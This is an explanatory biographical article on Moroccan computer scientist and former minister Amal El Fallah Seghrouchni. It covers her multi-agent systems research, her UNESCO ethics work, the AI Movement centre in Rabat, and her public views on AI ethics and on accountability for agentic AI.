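# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni: her leadership of AI Movement and her public positions on AI ethics

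## Who is Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, and what did she do in research and at UNESCO?

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a Moroccan computer scientist. For most of her career she worked in Paris on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs or robots have to coordinate. She was a professor at Sorbonne University, joined UNESCO's ethics commission in 2020 and became the founding executive president of AI Movement, the International Center for Artificial Intelligence of Morocco. From October 2024 to October 2026 she was Morocco's minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform.

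She took her doctorate at Pierre et Marie Curie University in Paris in 1991 and her habilitation, the French qualification for supervising research, at Paris 13 University in 2000, according to womentech.eu's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*. In 2006 she set up the multi-agent group at LIP6, the Sorbonne's computer science laboratory, and led it until 2021. According to *GC REAIM Commissioner*, a biography from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), she has supervised 35 doctorates and produced more than 200 papers and articles. The csauthors.net bibliography, *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, lists at least 182 papers between 1993 and 2026, which is roughly consistent given how such databases count. She was general chair of the 2020 edition of AAMAS, the main international conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, and programme chair of the 2025 edition.

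Her public roles in Morocco came later. In November 2022, King Mohammed VI named her one of 20 new members of the Higher Council for Education, Training and Scientific Research (Barlaman Today, *King Appoints New Members of Higher Council of Education*, 2022). He appointed her to the government on 23 October 2024 (Faouzi, *Morocco’s AI Trailblazer*, 2024). Her term ended when the king appointed a new government on 16 October 2026, and three days later she handed the ministry to Ahmed Rahhou. Some biographies are out of date, including UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, which still lists her as minister. It also lists her as honorary president of AI Movement.

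### Agents and multi-agent systems

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that is given a goal and chooses its own actions to reach it, depending on what it finds. Most software follows its instructions exactly, so a payroll program will get a case wrong if its programmer forgot to account for it. A multi-agent system puts several agents in one environment.

Plans that work separately can fail when carried out together, as when two delivery robots each have a good route through the same doorway. A central scheduler could resolve this if it knew every robot's goals and could always reach every robot, and where those conditions hold there is little reason to use anything else. Multi-agent research deals with the remaining cases, where machines have different owners, networks drop out, or surroundings change before the schedule is ready. The agents then have to exchange plans,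 notice conflicts and repair them. Researchers have worked on this since the 1980s, and LIRIS's *Team SyCoSMA*, the page of a multi-agent group in Lyon, presents that work as the history behind today's "agentic AI".

### Planning with recursive Petri nets

In the 1990s El Fallah Seghrouchni and Serge Haddad, a French computer scientist, proposed recursive Petri nets as a notation for showing which actions can happen at the same time. Agents need such a notation before they can compare plans.

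An ordinary Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which consume and produce them. A place stands for a condition such as "corridor free", and a token in it means that the condition holds. A transition stands for an action. Write $m$ for the marking (the number of tokens in every place), $\mathrm{Pre}(t)$ for the tokens that action $t$ uses up and $\mathrm{Post}(t)$ for those it produces. The action can happen when $m \ge \mathrm{Pre}(t)$, and afterwards the marking is

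$$m' = m - \mathrm{Pre}(t) + \mathrm{Post}(t).$$

Two actions that use different tokens can happen in either order or at once, but if both need the same single token, they compete for it.

Plans are usually nested, but an ordinary net is flat. Delivering samples, for example, includes getting to the east wing, which includes choosing a route. A recursive net therefore has abstract transitions as well as elementary ones. When an abstract transition fires, it takes its input tokens from the parent net and starts a child net with its own initial marking. The child may start children of its own. When the child reaches a final state, it disappears along with any unfinished descendants, and the parent receives the output tokens. The state of the whole plan is thus a tree of running nets. An agent can start executing the top of the tree before settling the details lower down, so planning and acting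 can alternate.

Haddad and Poitrenaud (1999), in *Theoretical Aspects of Recursive Petri Nets*, compared the sets of action sequences that different formalisms can generate. They proved that recursive nets can generate every set that ordinary Petri nets or context-free grammars (which describe nested structures) can, and some that neither can. A recursive net can enforce both "$n$ loadings, then $n$ trips, then $n$ deliveries" for any $n$, which is possible with an ordinary net but not a context-free grammar, and "undo an arbitrary series of steps in exactly the reverse order", which is possible with a context-free grammar but not an ordinary net.

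To illustrate coordination, suppose robot A carries samples east and robot B carries linen west through a corridor too narrow for both. Each robot's plan shows whether it is before the corridor, inside it or past it. Each plan also has a place called "corridor free" with one token, which the robot takes when it enters and returns when it leaves. Both plans work when checked separately.

Side by side, the two nets have $3 \times 3 = 9$ joint states, all of them reachable, including the one with both robots inside. A mechanical search through the reachable markings finds that state, which occurs because the model has two "corridor free" tokens for one corridor. Merging the two places into one place with one token makes the bad state unreachable, leaving eight. Adding a place "A has left", which A fills on leaving and B must empty before entering, settles the order in advance. Five states then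 remain, in a single line from "both before" to "both past", so neither robot gets stuck.

Waiting may not be the best repair. Suppose the crossing takes four minutes, A arrives at minute 2 and B at minute 3. B has to wait until minute 6 and comes out at minute 10. A six-minute detour would get it there at minute 9. If "get to the west wing" is an abstract action in B's plan, with both routes in the child net, B can switch to the detour without touching the parent plan or anything the robots have agreed about it. (The nets described here carry no clock, so the robots would have to keep the durations separately.)

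The method has drawbacks that don't appear in the toy case. Ten robots with three positions each already have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint states. Merging also assumes that agents will disclose their plans and describe the shared corridor in the same way. Later theorists found limits in the model itself. According to *Dynamic Recursive Petri Nets*, a child net's starting marking depends only on which transition called it, not on the caller's situation at that moment. The paper proposes an extension that removes this restriction.

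### CLAIM, a language for agents that move

Even with a notation for plans, someone still has to program the agents. El Fallah Seghrouchni worked on this problem with Alexandru Suna, also at LIP6, in *CLAIM* (El Fallah-Seghrouchni and Suna, 2004). The publisher's record gives the full name as Computational Language for Autonomous, Intelligent and Mobile Agents. A mobile agent is a running program that moves from one computer to another and continues running there. Sending the program to the data can reduce network traffic.

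El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna give the fullest account in *CLAIM and SyMPA*. They objected that designers thought in terms of agents with goals but then had to program them as Java objects. Existing tools for mobile agents mostly moved objects and processes around, with little support for reasoning. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna wanted one language that supported both mobility and reasoning.

A CLAIM agent is a container that has a parent and may hold sub-agents. It keeps a list of known facts, a list of goals, a queue of messages and a set of capabilities. Each capability has up to four parts: a message that triggers it, a condition, a process to run and the resulting effects. The agent can work forwards by taking a message from the queue, finding the capabilities it triggers, checking their conditions and running them. It can also work backwards from a goal to a capability with the right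 effect. If that capability's condition requires another effect first, the agent adds that effect to its own goals, or requests it from another agent if the condition names one.

The pair borrowed their rules for movement from the ambient calculus, a mathematical notation for processes that sit inside nested boundaries and can cross them. An agent can enter a neighbour, leave its parent or migrate directly into a distant agent, and its sub-agents go with it. In one of their applications, an electronic market moves to another computer, with all its departments inside, to look for customers. An agent can also dissolve its boundary, and its parent inherits its knowledge and capabilities, so a program can acquire new skills while running. The original calculus checks only whether the two parties are in the right positions. CLAIM adds a request for permission, which an agent grants unless its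 programmer has written a refusal.

El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna also describe a case in which coordination can still fail. One agent is about to enter a second agent, which is about to leave the place they share. Either move may happen first. If the second agent leaves first, the two are no longer neighbours, so the first cannot enter and waits, perhaps for ever. The platform guarantees that one of these two outcomes will occur, but not which one. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna do not call the waiting a deadlock, because the second agent might come back. That definition is defensible, but the first agent's task may still never be finished.

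CLAIM programs ran on SyMPA, a platform written in Java. When an agent moved, SyMPA saved its state, encrypted it, sent it over the network and resumed the agent where it had stopped, except that any Java routine it had called started again from the beginning. The pair used the system for digital libraries, for sharing work between computers and for a model of the coffee market in Veracruz, Mexico. They took these applications as proof that the language was expressive and the platform robust. The first claim seems fair, but the second rests on tests of what they called a prototype, with up to 30 agents on one computer and up to ten connected computers. Their method for proving programs correct was also unfinished. They hoped to run agents on mobile devices as well. In *S-CLAIM*, Baljak, Benea and colleagues (2014), including El Fallah Seghrouchni, did so with a lighter version of the language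 and demonstrated it in a smart room.

Her applied work includes radar. She was an outside collaborator at Thales Airborne Systems, part of the French defence and electronics group, from 2009 to 2015. She later held the Thales chair on hybrid AI for cognitive radars at Sorbonne University's AI centre in Abu Dhabi; HCSS gives no starting year. A cognitive radar adjusts the signals it sends according to the echoes it receives, and "hybrid" AI usually means learned models combined with explicit rules or physical knowledge. Papers with her name on them continued to appear while she was a minister, including one from 2025 on defending language models against a form of manipulation.

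### COMEST and the UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO set up COMEST, its World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, in 1998. It has eighteen members from science, law, philosophy and other fields, according to *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni appointed to UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics* (2020), from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. Its mandate is to formulate ethical principles that decision-makers can use as criteria (Sydnes, *COMEST*, 2021). It advises but cannot make rules.

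Her first term ran from 2020 to 2023, according to Hatim (2020), in *Morocco's Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Joins UNESCO Ethics Commission*. UNESCO's official member list, *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), gives her dates as 2020 to 2027, which means a second four-year term. The list came out two months before she entered the government, so it doesn't show whether she kept her seat as a minister.

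Her first term overlapped with UNESCO's largest piece of work on AI, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Member states adopted the text on 23 November 2021. It sets out general values, then principles, then what governments should do.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| 4 values | human rights and dignity; flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
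| 10 principles | proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance |
| 11 policy areas | ethical impact assessment; governance and stewardship; data policy; development and international cooperation; environment and ecosystems; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

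Some of the principles are quite specific. It should always be possible to trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. El Fallah Seghrouchni has since argued something similar about AI agents. Life-and-death decisions should, as a rule, stay with humans. The best-known sentence is in paragraph 26: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." (Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them accordingly.) This is weaker than a ban, though people often call it one. The paragraph uses the word "should" and defines neither practice. Member states undertook only to apply the whole text "on a voluntary basis", and it sets no penalty for governments that ignore it.

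UNESCO relies mostly on help and publicity to get governments to act. One tool is its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), a long questionnaire that a national team works through with UNESCO staff. The questions cover a country's laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure, including whether the government informs people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. The result is a country report and a list of suggested reforms. UNESCO does not use the assessments to rank countries.

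Short biographies make it easy to confuse the three different groups of experts involved, so it can be hard to tell how much of this work is El Fallah Seghrouchni's.

COMEST prepared a preliminary study on AI ethics in 2019, the year before she joined, and the Recommendation cites it. A separate Ad Hoc Expert Group, which UNESCO's director-general set up in March 2020, drafted the Recommendation. The group had 24 members, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. They worked online and produced a first version by early May, as recorded in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Governments then negotiated the text in two sessions in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records about 300 participants, representing 102 member states. After the adoption,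 a High-Level Expert Group of more than 20 people advised UNESCO on applying the text and helped design the questionnaire.

El Fallah Seghrouchni was certainly a member of COMEST, UNESCO's standing ethics commission, but it is not established that she belonged to either of the two groups that worked on the Recommendation. Membership could overlap. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, the South African philosopher who chaired the drafters, also sat on COMEST and joined the later work on implementation, according to World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*. El Fallah Seghrouchni's COMEST seat therefore doesn't show whether she was a drafter. Her long biography at HCSS mentions COMEST and a UNESCO expert group on AI and the futures of learning, but neither of the groups that worked on the Recommendation. The biography may be incomplete, but it lists many committees, and it would be odd to omit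 a part in drafting the first global text on AI ethics. Unless a UNESCO membership list shows otherwise, the evidence supports saying that she sat on COMEST while the Recommendation was being written, but not that she was one of its drafters.

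## What did she build at AI Movement?

While a member of COMEST, El Fallah Seghrouchni also set up and ran AI Movement, a research and training centre in Rabat. The centre is an association affiliated to Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P). According to Resilient Digital Africa, the foundation of OCP, Morocco's state-controlled phosphate and fertiliser group, created the university. OCP also provides part of the centre's budget.

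### Founding, mandate and money

Accounts of when the centre began differ. UM6P dates its creation to 2022 in *AI Mouvement Restructures Its Governance to Strengthen Ethical and Sustainable AI*. Barlaman Today's *Morocco seeks to lead in AI but will need to allocate more* (2024) cites a report in the French newspaper Le Monde that OCP and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) co-founded it in 2021. Resilient Digital Africa puts the launch at the end of 2022.

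The latest of these dates is probably when the building opened. UM6P's *The launch of Ai Movement* describes a three-day opening of the "Ai Dome" on the Rabat campus, from 9 to 11 November. The centre was already operating by then, since it had signed a partnership agreement with UNESCO in July 2022, according to GCED Clearinghouse's *Ai movement, launches its second Summer Camp*, which reproduces a UNESCO article. So 2022 is the best founding date, though preparations may well have started in 2021, the year El Fallah Seghrouchni stopped leading her group at LIP6.

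MIT's role is more doubtful. In *The Executive President's Message*, El Fallah Seghrouchni wrote that "we" created the centre within UM6P, and she did not mention MIT. The Barlaman Today article also calls MIT a model for the centre, which is a much looser connection than founding it.

The centre aims to make Morocco a regional hub for AI, according to UM6P's *The Moroccan International Center for Artificial Intelligence*. El Fallah Seghrouchni's message adds a more testable aim, which is technology close enough to practical use (a high "readiness level") for companies and public bodies to take it over.

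AI Movement's budget was modest for such a broad mandate. Barlaman Today reports that OCP contributed about €1 million a year, and that research contracts and training fees had raised the budget to €3.5 million by 2023. If OCP paid its usual amount that year, the centre earned roughly 70% of its income itself. Le Monde compared the budget with the more than a billion dollars MIT had put into its AI school, but the Moroccan centre still had more money than similar UNESCO-backed centres in Saudi Arabia and Slovenia. In March 2024 El Fallah Seghrouchni was supervising seven teacher-researchers and 18 doctoral students. UM6P later counted more than 30 AI specialists.

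The centre can also use computers owned by the university, UM6P. El Fallah Seghrouchni called UM6P's data centre the largest in Africa. UM6P has said that its supercomputer ranks 98th in the world and first in Africa, but that ranking measures computing power, not the data centre's size.

### The seven pillars

El Fallah Seghrouchni set out the centre's seven "pillars" in Industrie du Maroc's *Interview with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, two months before she became a minister. They were research and development, training, innovation, knowledge transfer, strategic studies, field studies, and collaborations. Her message on the centre's website also lists seven, but it separates research from development and omits collaborations. UM6P's page has a third version, which includes attracting foreign experts and raising public awareness. The pillars are therefore better read as a description of the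 centre's work than as seven departments.

Outside reports confirm some of the activities, while others are supported only by El Fallah Seghrouchni's own statements. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, covered a student hackathon on women's empowerment that the centre organised with UN Women Morocco. *Trusted artificial intelligence*, by the Royal Institute for Strategic Studies (IRES), describes a meeting on 4 March 2024 at which IRES and AI Movement brought together Moroccan and foreign experts to discuss AI and Morocco's development.

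| Pillar | What the centre ran | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | doctoral projects, including work on drone swarms | Barlaman Today |
| Training | executive master's courses, courses for companies, programmes for children aged 8 to 14 | her interview |
| Innovation | the hackathon; forums for start-ups | ActuIA; her interview |
| Knowledge transfer | research contracts with companies; an app for people who cannot read | Barlaman Today |
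| Strategic studies | the 2024 discussion day; a study of AI in industry | IRES; her interview |
| Field studies | research into local needs in Morocco and Africa, with no study named | her interview |
| Collaborations | training for African women with UNESCO and the OCP Foundation | GCED Clearinghouse |

The field studies have the least evidence to support them. The children's programmes are also hard to assess, because El Fallah Seghrouchni gave no enrolment figures and did not describe what the children learned.

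### An app for women who cannot read, and other research

The centre's flagship product is Tarjwomen, a phone app. A user scans a document in French or English and hears it in Darija, the Arabic dialect that most Moroccans speak. Houda Saffi, a doctoral student at the centre, told Le Monde that many women in the countryside still cannot read, and that the app lets them understand a medical prescription without showing it to someone else.

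An app like this has to recognise the printed words, translate them and speak the result, and an error at any stage carries through to the end. Darija makes the work harder because it has no standard spelling, and models have much less written Darija than French or English to learn from. If the app gets a dose wrong, a user who cannot read cannot check it against the page. The centre did build the app, but neither El Fallah Seghrouchni's interview nor the Barlaman Today report includes an error rate or the number of women who use it.

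Other doctoral students worked on drone swarms, a subject close to El Fallah Seghrouchni's own field. They wanted to cut a swarm's energy use, let the drones navigate for themselves, and move decisions from a central controller to the individual drones, so that more could fly together.

El Fallah Seghrouchni listed several more projects in the slide presentation *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. One estimates how wealth is distributed across an area from a satellite image, sorting the area into poor, average and industrial zones. Such a map could help a government whose household surveys are out of date, but someone would first have to compare the estimates with good survey data. Another is "multimodal" breast cancer screening, which usually means combining different kinds of data, such as scans and patient records. The slides contain no test results for either project, and only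 the names of three others (CityPol, Mamah and ISYS).

### African Women in Tech and AI

The evidence is much better for the training programme African Women in Tech and AI. AI Movement ran it with UNESCO and the OCP Foundation, which committed $500,000 for 2023 to 2025. The programme was for women with a scientific background who wanted to start a business using AI, according to AI Movement's *African Women in Tech and AI Program*. The partners planned to train 150 women and support about thirty projects, according to the University of Sidi Bel Abbès' *Call for applications*.

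Participants began with an online course in data science, programming, machine learning and AI ethics. They then spent two weeks at a summer camp in Rabat, where they studied project management, market research and leadership. At the end they presented their business ideas to a panel from the three partners, which chose which projects would receive money and a place in the centre's incubator.

The first camp opened in August 2023, as Barlaman Today's *UM6P opens summer camp for African women in tech* (2023) reported. The pilot had 34 women from 11 countries, and the panel chose eight projects. The 2024 camp had 15 projects and 80 women from 28 countries. The third group had 30 women, according to UM6P's *Ai Movement welcomed 30 African women innovators*, although the partners had planned for 36. The three rounds had 144 women in total, just short of the target.

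The 2024 winners came from 11 countries. Their projects included a warning system for floods and landslides in Burundi, a tool to encourage HIV testing among young people in Kenya and a way of identifying crop pests from images of soil in Uganda. UNESCO (2024) reported that more than half of the winning projects dealt with health, education or agriculture. The centre's list of winners confirms this, with eight of the 15 projects in those fields (four in agriculture, two in health and two in education).

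These numbers are good evidence of how many women took part but weaker evidence of what the training achieved, because UNESCO was reporting on a programme it helped run. The budget was small, at about $3,300 for each of the 150 planned places. If the grants to the winners came out of the same money, they cannot have been large.

At least some of the businesses seem to have lasted. *UNESCO AI initiatives driving sustainable development in Africa* (Abbe, 2026) describes two of the 2024 winners as part of a group due at a UNESCO conference in March 2026. MAEIA, from Morocco, uses sensors and machine-learning models to find water leaks early. Fezzant, from Nigeria, checks whether people with different needs can use cybersecurity tools. Abbe does not report customers, income or the amount of water saved. El Fallah Seghrouchni had already raised the problem of selling such products in 2024, when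 she told Le Monde, "The question now is how to sell these emerging innovations." She also named the lack of funding as the weak point of AI in Africa.

### UNESCO Category 2 status

In November 2023 AI Movement became a Category 2 centre, which means it works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of UNESCO. Under the rules UNESCO (2016) set for such centres, one or more member states propose a centre, UNESCO's director-general carries out a feasibility study, the Executive Board makes a recommendation, and the General Conference of member states decides. These rules are older than AI Movement's application, so some details may have changed.

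Morocco promoted the centre at UNESCO before the vote on its Category II status. In March 2023, the Moroccan delegation held a conference on AI and African development at UNESCO's Paris headquarters with AI Movement and UNESCO's Africa department, according to Ai movement's *Moroccan delegation at UNESCO hosts conference on AI*. Zouiten (2023) reported in *Morocco's Ai Movement-UM6P Receives UNESCO Category II Status in Paris* that the General Conference approved the status on 14 November.

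The parties still had to agree on terms. UNESCO's model agreement for these centres is between UNESCO and the host government, but here the centre signed as well. Morocco World News reported that the signing would take place at an AI forum the centre hosted in Rabat in June 2024. UNESCO (2024) confirmed in July that all three had signed, and described the agreement as "two years in the making".

A Category 2 centre has to contribute directly to UNESCO's programme in return for its status. UNESCO (2016) expects these centres to provide services and technical help to member states and UNESCO field offices, and requires a formal review before it renews an agreement. AI Movement's task is to build skills and institutions for responsible AI, especially in Africa. Its most concrete commitment is a joint plan with UNESCO to train 5,000 African civil servants in AI and digital transformation over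 three years, about 35 times the number of people the women's programme reached in its first three rounds.

The states that host UNESCO Category 2 centres finance them directly, according to UM6P's *Le Centre international d'intelligence artificielle du Maroc* (2023). UNESCO does not normally fund their work. Morocco World News quoted El Fallah Seghrouchni as saying that the Category 2 label would "attract investments and draw in top-tier talent".

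She also said that the centre was joining a network of institutions chosen for their excellence. UNESCO uses similar language. The process starts with a request from a government and ends with a decision by governments. It includes a feasibility study of the proposed centre but no test of the AI systems that the centre builds. Category 2 status therefore does not show that Tarjwomen translates a prescription correctly or that a cancer screening tool is safe. It also does not certify that Morocco follows the UNESCO Recommendation.

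AI Movement was the first Category 2 centre for AI in Africa, as both UM6P and UNESCO (2024) state. The same session of the General Conference also approved Category 2 status for an AI centre in Riyadh, according to Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status*.

### The change of leadership

El Fallah Seghrouchni led the centre until she joined the government in October 2024, according to Morocco World News (2024). UM6P then made her honorary president and appointed Btissam El Khamlichi, a professor at the centre who specialises in AI for sustainable resources, as general director. UM6P put El Khamlichi in charge of its main projects, in particular ethical AI for sustainable development in Africa. The centre's website still listed El Fallah Seghrouchni as executive president in mid-2026.

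Since then, the centre has mostly continued what she started. It took in the third group of women, and El Khamlichi was listed as a speaker for the March 2026 conference at UNESCO on young people and digital technology. A post about UNESCO's Africa work, which PulseAugur summarised by machine, puts the number of women entrepreneurs supported at more than 150. That is slightly more than the 144 in the three known groups, so it may include a later intake or women from other UNESCO programmes.

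UNESCO, UM6P and the OCP Foundation have also begun a larger joint programme, described in 7news' *UNESCO, UM6P & OCP launch $6M initiative to power Africa's knowledge-led future*. It has five parts, covers education, science, technology and culture, and includes AI among its themes. UNESCO and the university lead it, so its $6 million should not count as income for AI Movement. The centre's own largest commitment is still to train 5,000 civil servants. Under the timetable UNESCO announced in July 2024, the partners have until mid-2027 to finish the training, and it is unclear how many people they have trained so far.

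## What has she argued about AI ethics and about Africa?

El Fallah Seghrouchni has given her views on AI mostly in interviews and short speeches. In the summer of 2024 she still spoke as a researcher and head of AI Movement. From October 2024 she spoke as a minister, so some of her statements defended Moroccan policy, as anyone in the post probably would have.

### Skills, access and inclusion

In her 2024 interview with Industrie du Maroc, she named training as the main obstacle to AI in Morocco. She said the country lacked qualified specialists and senior people to mentor younger ones. She also mentioned poor internet access in rural areas and low public acceptance of AI, which she attributed to fears about jobs and personal data.

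She sounded more optimistic as a minister. She said at the World Bank in Washington in March 2025 that Morocco had reached 90% connectivity, according to the Embassy of Morocco in the United States' *Morocco Advocates for a Balanced Approach to AI Development*. The two statements are compatible, since a national rate of 90% can coexist with a large rural gap. The earlier one is more useful to anyone planning an AI service for villages.

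For her, inclusion has mostly meant access to connections, training and usable tools. She has said much less about bias. A model that learns mainly from records about men, for example, may work badly for women. She could have discussed this at a UN session in Geneva in July 2026. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, told the same panel that 44% of the AI systems assessed showed gender bias, according to the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, an automatic transcript of the session. The moderator then let each speaker choose between AI agents and the effects of AI on children, gender or disability, and El Fallah Seghrouchni chose agents. The accounts of her speeches in Paris, Washington and Rabat don't include an argument about biased data or African languages either. AI Movement did work on both problems, through its Darija reading app and its courses for African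 women.

### Computing power and digital sovereignty

As minister, she argued at a summer university in Rabat in 2025 or 2026 that developing countries generally lack both the computing power and the storage to develop AI on a continental scale. She wanted countries to work on the problem together and to build infrastructure that would meet young people's needs, according to *السغروشني*, on the website of Morocco's Authenticity and Modernity Party (PAM).

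Her own figures for Morocco show how large the shortage is. In Washington she put the capacity of the data centre she called Africa's largest at 3.1 petaflops, or $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ calculations a second. As a rough illustration, take a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and train it on 300 billion word fragments. The usual estimate is six calculations per parameter per fragment:

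$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}.$$

At 3.1 petaflops, that would take more than three years of continuous computing. Less precise arithmetic would shorten the time considerably, but the leading models of 2026 need far more computation than GPT-3 did.

In the same Washington speech, she called for a balance between digital sovereignty and interoperability, and did not conclude that each country should build everything itself. Digital sovereignty is a state's control over its data, computing and software, while interoperability lets systems from different makers exchange data and work together. Under her "hybrid approach", states would "retain control over their critical infrastructures and sensitive data" and still take part in a shared AI ecosystem. In 2024 she had made a related commercial argument that Morocco should follow international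 AI standards so that it could export its products.

The approach is clearer for data than for models. A health ministry could keep patient records in Rabat and send questions to a foreign model through a standard interface, but the foreign company could still change the model, raise the price or withdraw the service. Interoperability would help the ministry switch suppliers only if another supplier had a good enough model. In the embassy's account, she left open whether a state needs models of its own.

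It is also unclear how Morocco's ambitions fit with her call for joint African work. In 2024 she said Morocco could play a leading role in AI in Africa, and in Washington she said it might become the continent's leading country by 2030. Morocco could both lead and share, for instance by giving its neighbours time on its computers, but the embassy's account contains no such offer.

### "Nothing to fear"

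El Fallah Seghrouchni led Morocco's delegation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. There she told the state news agency that AI was no longer a luxury and was nothing to fear, according to PAM's *أمل فلاح السغروشني تمثل المغرب في قمة العمل حول الذكاء الاصطناعي بباريس*. She added that developing it would take heavy investment in infrastructure and in training young Moroccans.

Taken literally, her "nothing to fear" remark contradicts the warnings about manipulation that she gave before and after it. She was probably responding to the low public acceptance she had complained about in 2024. Morocco had just joined Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest with $400 million in initial funding. She said that one of its aims was to ease people's fears, and that it should give every country trustworthy AI suited to its needs. Her case for using AI under safeguards is reasonable,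 but the remark summarizes it poorly.

### Can AI deliver 79% of the Sustainable Development Goals?

At the Rabat summer university, she also said that AI could make it possible to reach 79% of the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN member states want to meet by 2030. The number almost certainly comes from *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa et al., 2020), but the paper's figure is a count of something else.

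The UN divides its 17 goals into 169 more specific targets. Vinuesa and colleagues judged whether published evidence suggested that AI might help or hinder each target. They found that it might help with 134 targets (79%) and might hinder 59 (35%). El Fallah Seghrouchni cites the 79% as a share of goals rather than targets, presents possible help as achievement and leaves out the 35%.

The two lists add up to 193, 24 more than the number of targets, so at least 24 targets must be on both. An energy target could be on both because AI can help a power grid use more wind and solar electricity, while data centres add to demand. Counting targets also gives a slight benefit the same weight as a decisive one. PAM paraphrased her talk, so she may have included a qualification that the party left out of its report.

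Her own point about computing power is another reason for caution, because a country without computers or trained staff will get less of the help. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Geneva session that even a beneficial use of AI in one region can worsen inequalities elsewhere.

### Manipulation that people cannot see

When Industrie du Maroc asked her about ethics in 2024, El Fallah Seghrouchni named "cognitive manipulation" and harm to human dignity as concerns. She expanded on cognitive manipulation in Geneva two years later, as a minister. She said most regulation deals with things outside people, such as the climate, but an algorithm that manipulates a child's psychology works inside the child, where nobody can measure or even perceive the effect. She asked how anyone could "audit our neurons", and praised Chile for proposing cognitive rights in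 the early 2020s. Chile did amend its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information taken from it, but its lawmakers were thinking mainly of a narrower problem, devices that read or alter the brain.

She went too far in saying that nobody can measure such effects. Researchers can randomly assign teenagers to two versions of a video feed, then compare the groups' attitudes. This can reveal an average effect that no participant noticed. But it can't establish that the feed changed a particular child, which is what a court would usually want to know, so her doubts about existing legal remedies still stand.

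She also said that regulators would have to open AI's "black boxes", and that very few lawyers or sociologists could understand what was in them. Even AI researchers sometimes lack the tools. She argued that accountability requires people to work out cause and effect inside these systems, and that the technical work was "very far from where we need to be".

### Who is responsible when AI agents cause harm?

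In May 2026 she promoted AI as a way to simplify relations between the state and its citizens and make government more transparent, according to H24info's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* (2026). In Geneva she described how one kind of AI could make official decisions harder to understand.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July, with representatives of more than 170 countries, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Gouvernance de l'IA* (2026). She was on the human rights panel on the second day. The moderator asked for 30-second answers in the final round, so she had to condense a difficult argument about agentic AI, in which several agents carry out a task and pass work to one another.

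She called responsibility for these systems probably one of the biggest legal challenges of the decade, because each agent acts autonomously and no single human is directly behind the final decision. When something goes wrong, nobody knows which agent to hold responsible or how to divide responsibility among them. She compared this to three people who each do a small part of a job that turns out badly. Someone then has to find out who made the mistake and when. She said that tracing a mistake back to its source is extremely difficult with models that have billions of parameters.

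To show the scale of the problem, she said that Morocco's administration handles about 52 million transactions a year, according to *السغروشني تدعو إلى إرساء نموذج جديد لمساءلة أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيلة* (أبوالخيرات, 2026). The UN transcript has 52 million "every day", but it was produced by automatic speech recognition from an interpreter's English. Morocco has roughly 37 million people, so only the annual figure is plausible. Maroc.ma's *المغرب يدعو إلى إرساء نموذج جديد لمساءلة أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيلة* also has the annual figure, but it is a copy of the same press report, not independent confirmation. She did not say that AI agents already handle these transactions.

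Suppose, purely as an illustration, that they did. Five agents work in a chain, each is right 99.9% of the time, their errors are independent, and any one error spoils the result. The number of faulty results in a year would be

$$52{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.999^5) \approx 259{,}000.$$

That is about 710 cases a day from agents that almost never fail. Under these assumptions, however, only about 500 of the 259,000 cases would involve more than one mistaken agent. In nearly all the others, good records would show which agent went wrong, so responsibility would not have to be divided.

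In the harder cases, no agent makes a mistake. For example, a benefit might be limited to families with a monthly income below 3,000 dirhams. One agent reads an income of 2,996 dirhams and rounds it to the nearest ten, as its instructions require. The next agent receives 3,000, which is not below the limit, and refuses a family entitled to the benefit. Multi-agent researchers like El Fallah Seghrouchni have long dealt with such failures.

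### Her remedy

She proposed "unfolding" an agentic system into a non-deterministic causal graph, with a node for each action and arrows to the later actions it influenced. "Non-deterministic" means that the same starting point can lead to different next steps, so the graph has to include several possible paths. People could then ask which rights apply at each node and find where the law offers no protection.

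Her term almost certainly means "unfolding", though the Arabic press report translates it as "decoupling", which makes little sense here. "Unfolding" is an established term in the theory of Petri nets, the notation she worked with in the 1990s. Unfolding a net means writing out its possible runs as a graph without loops. Neither account of the speech mentions Petri nets, but her description is very close to that technique.

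In the benefit example, the graph would show four steps in order: reading the income, rounding it, checking it against the limit and sending the refusal. An investigator could repeat the process without the rounding and see the claim succeed. Data protection law might cover the first step and a right of appeal might cover the last, with no rule covering the rounding, which would be the sort of gap she wants to find.

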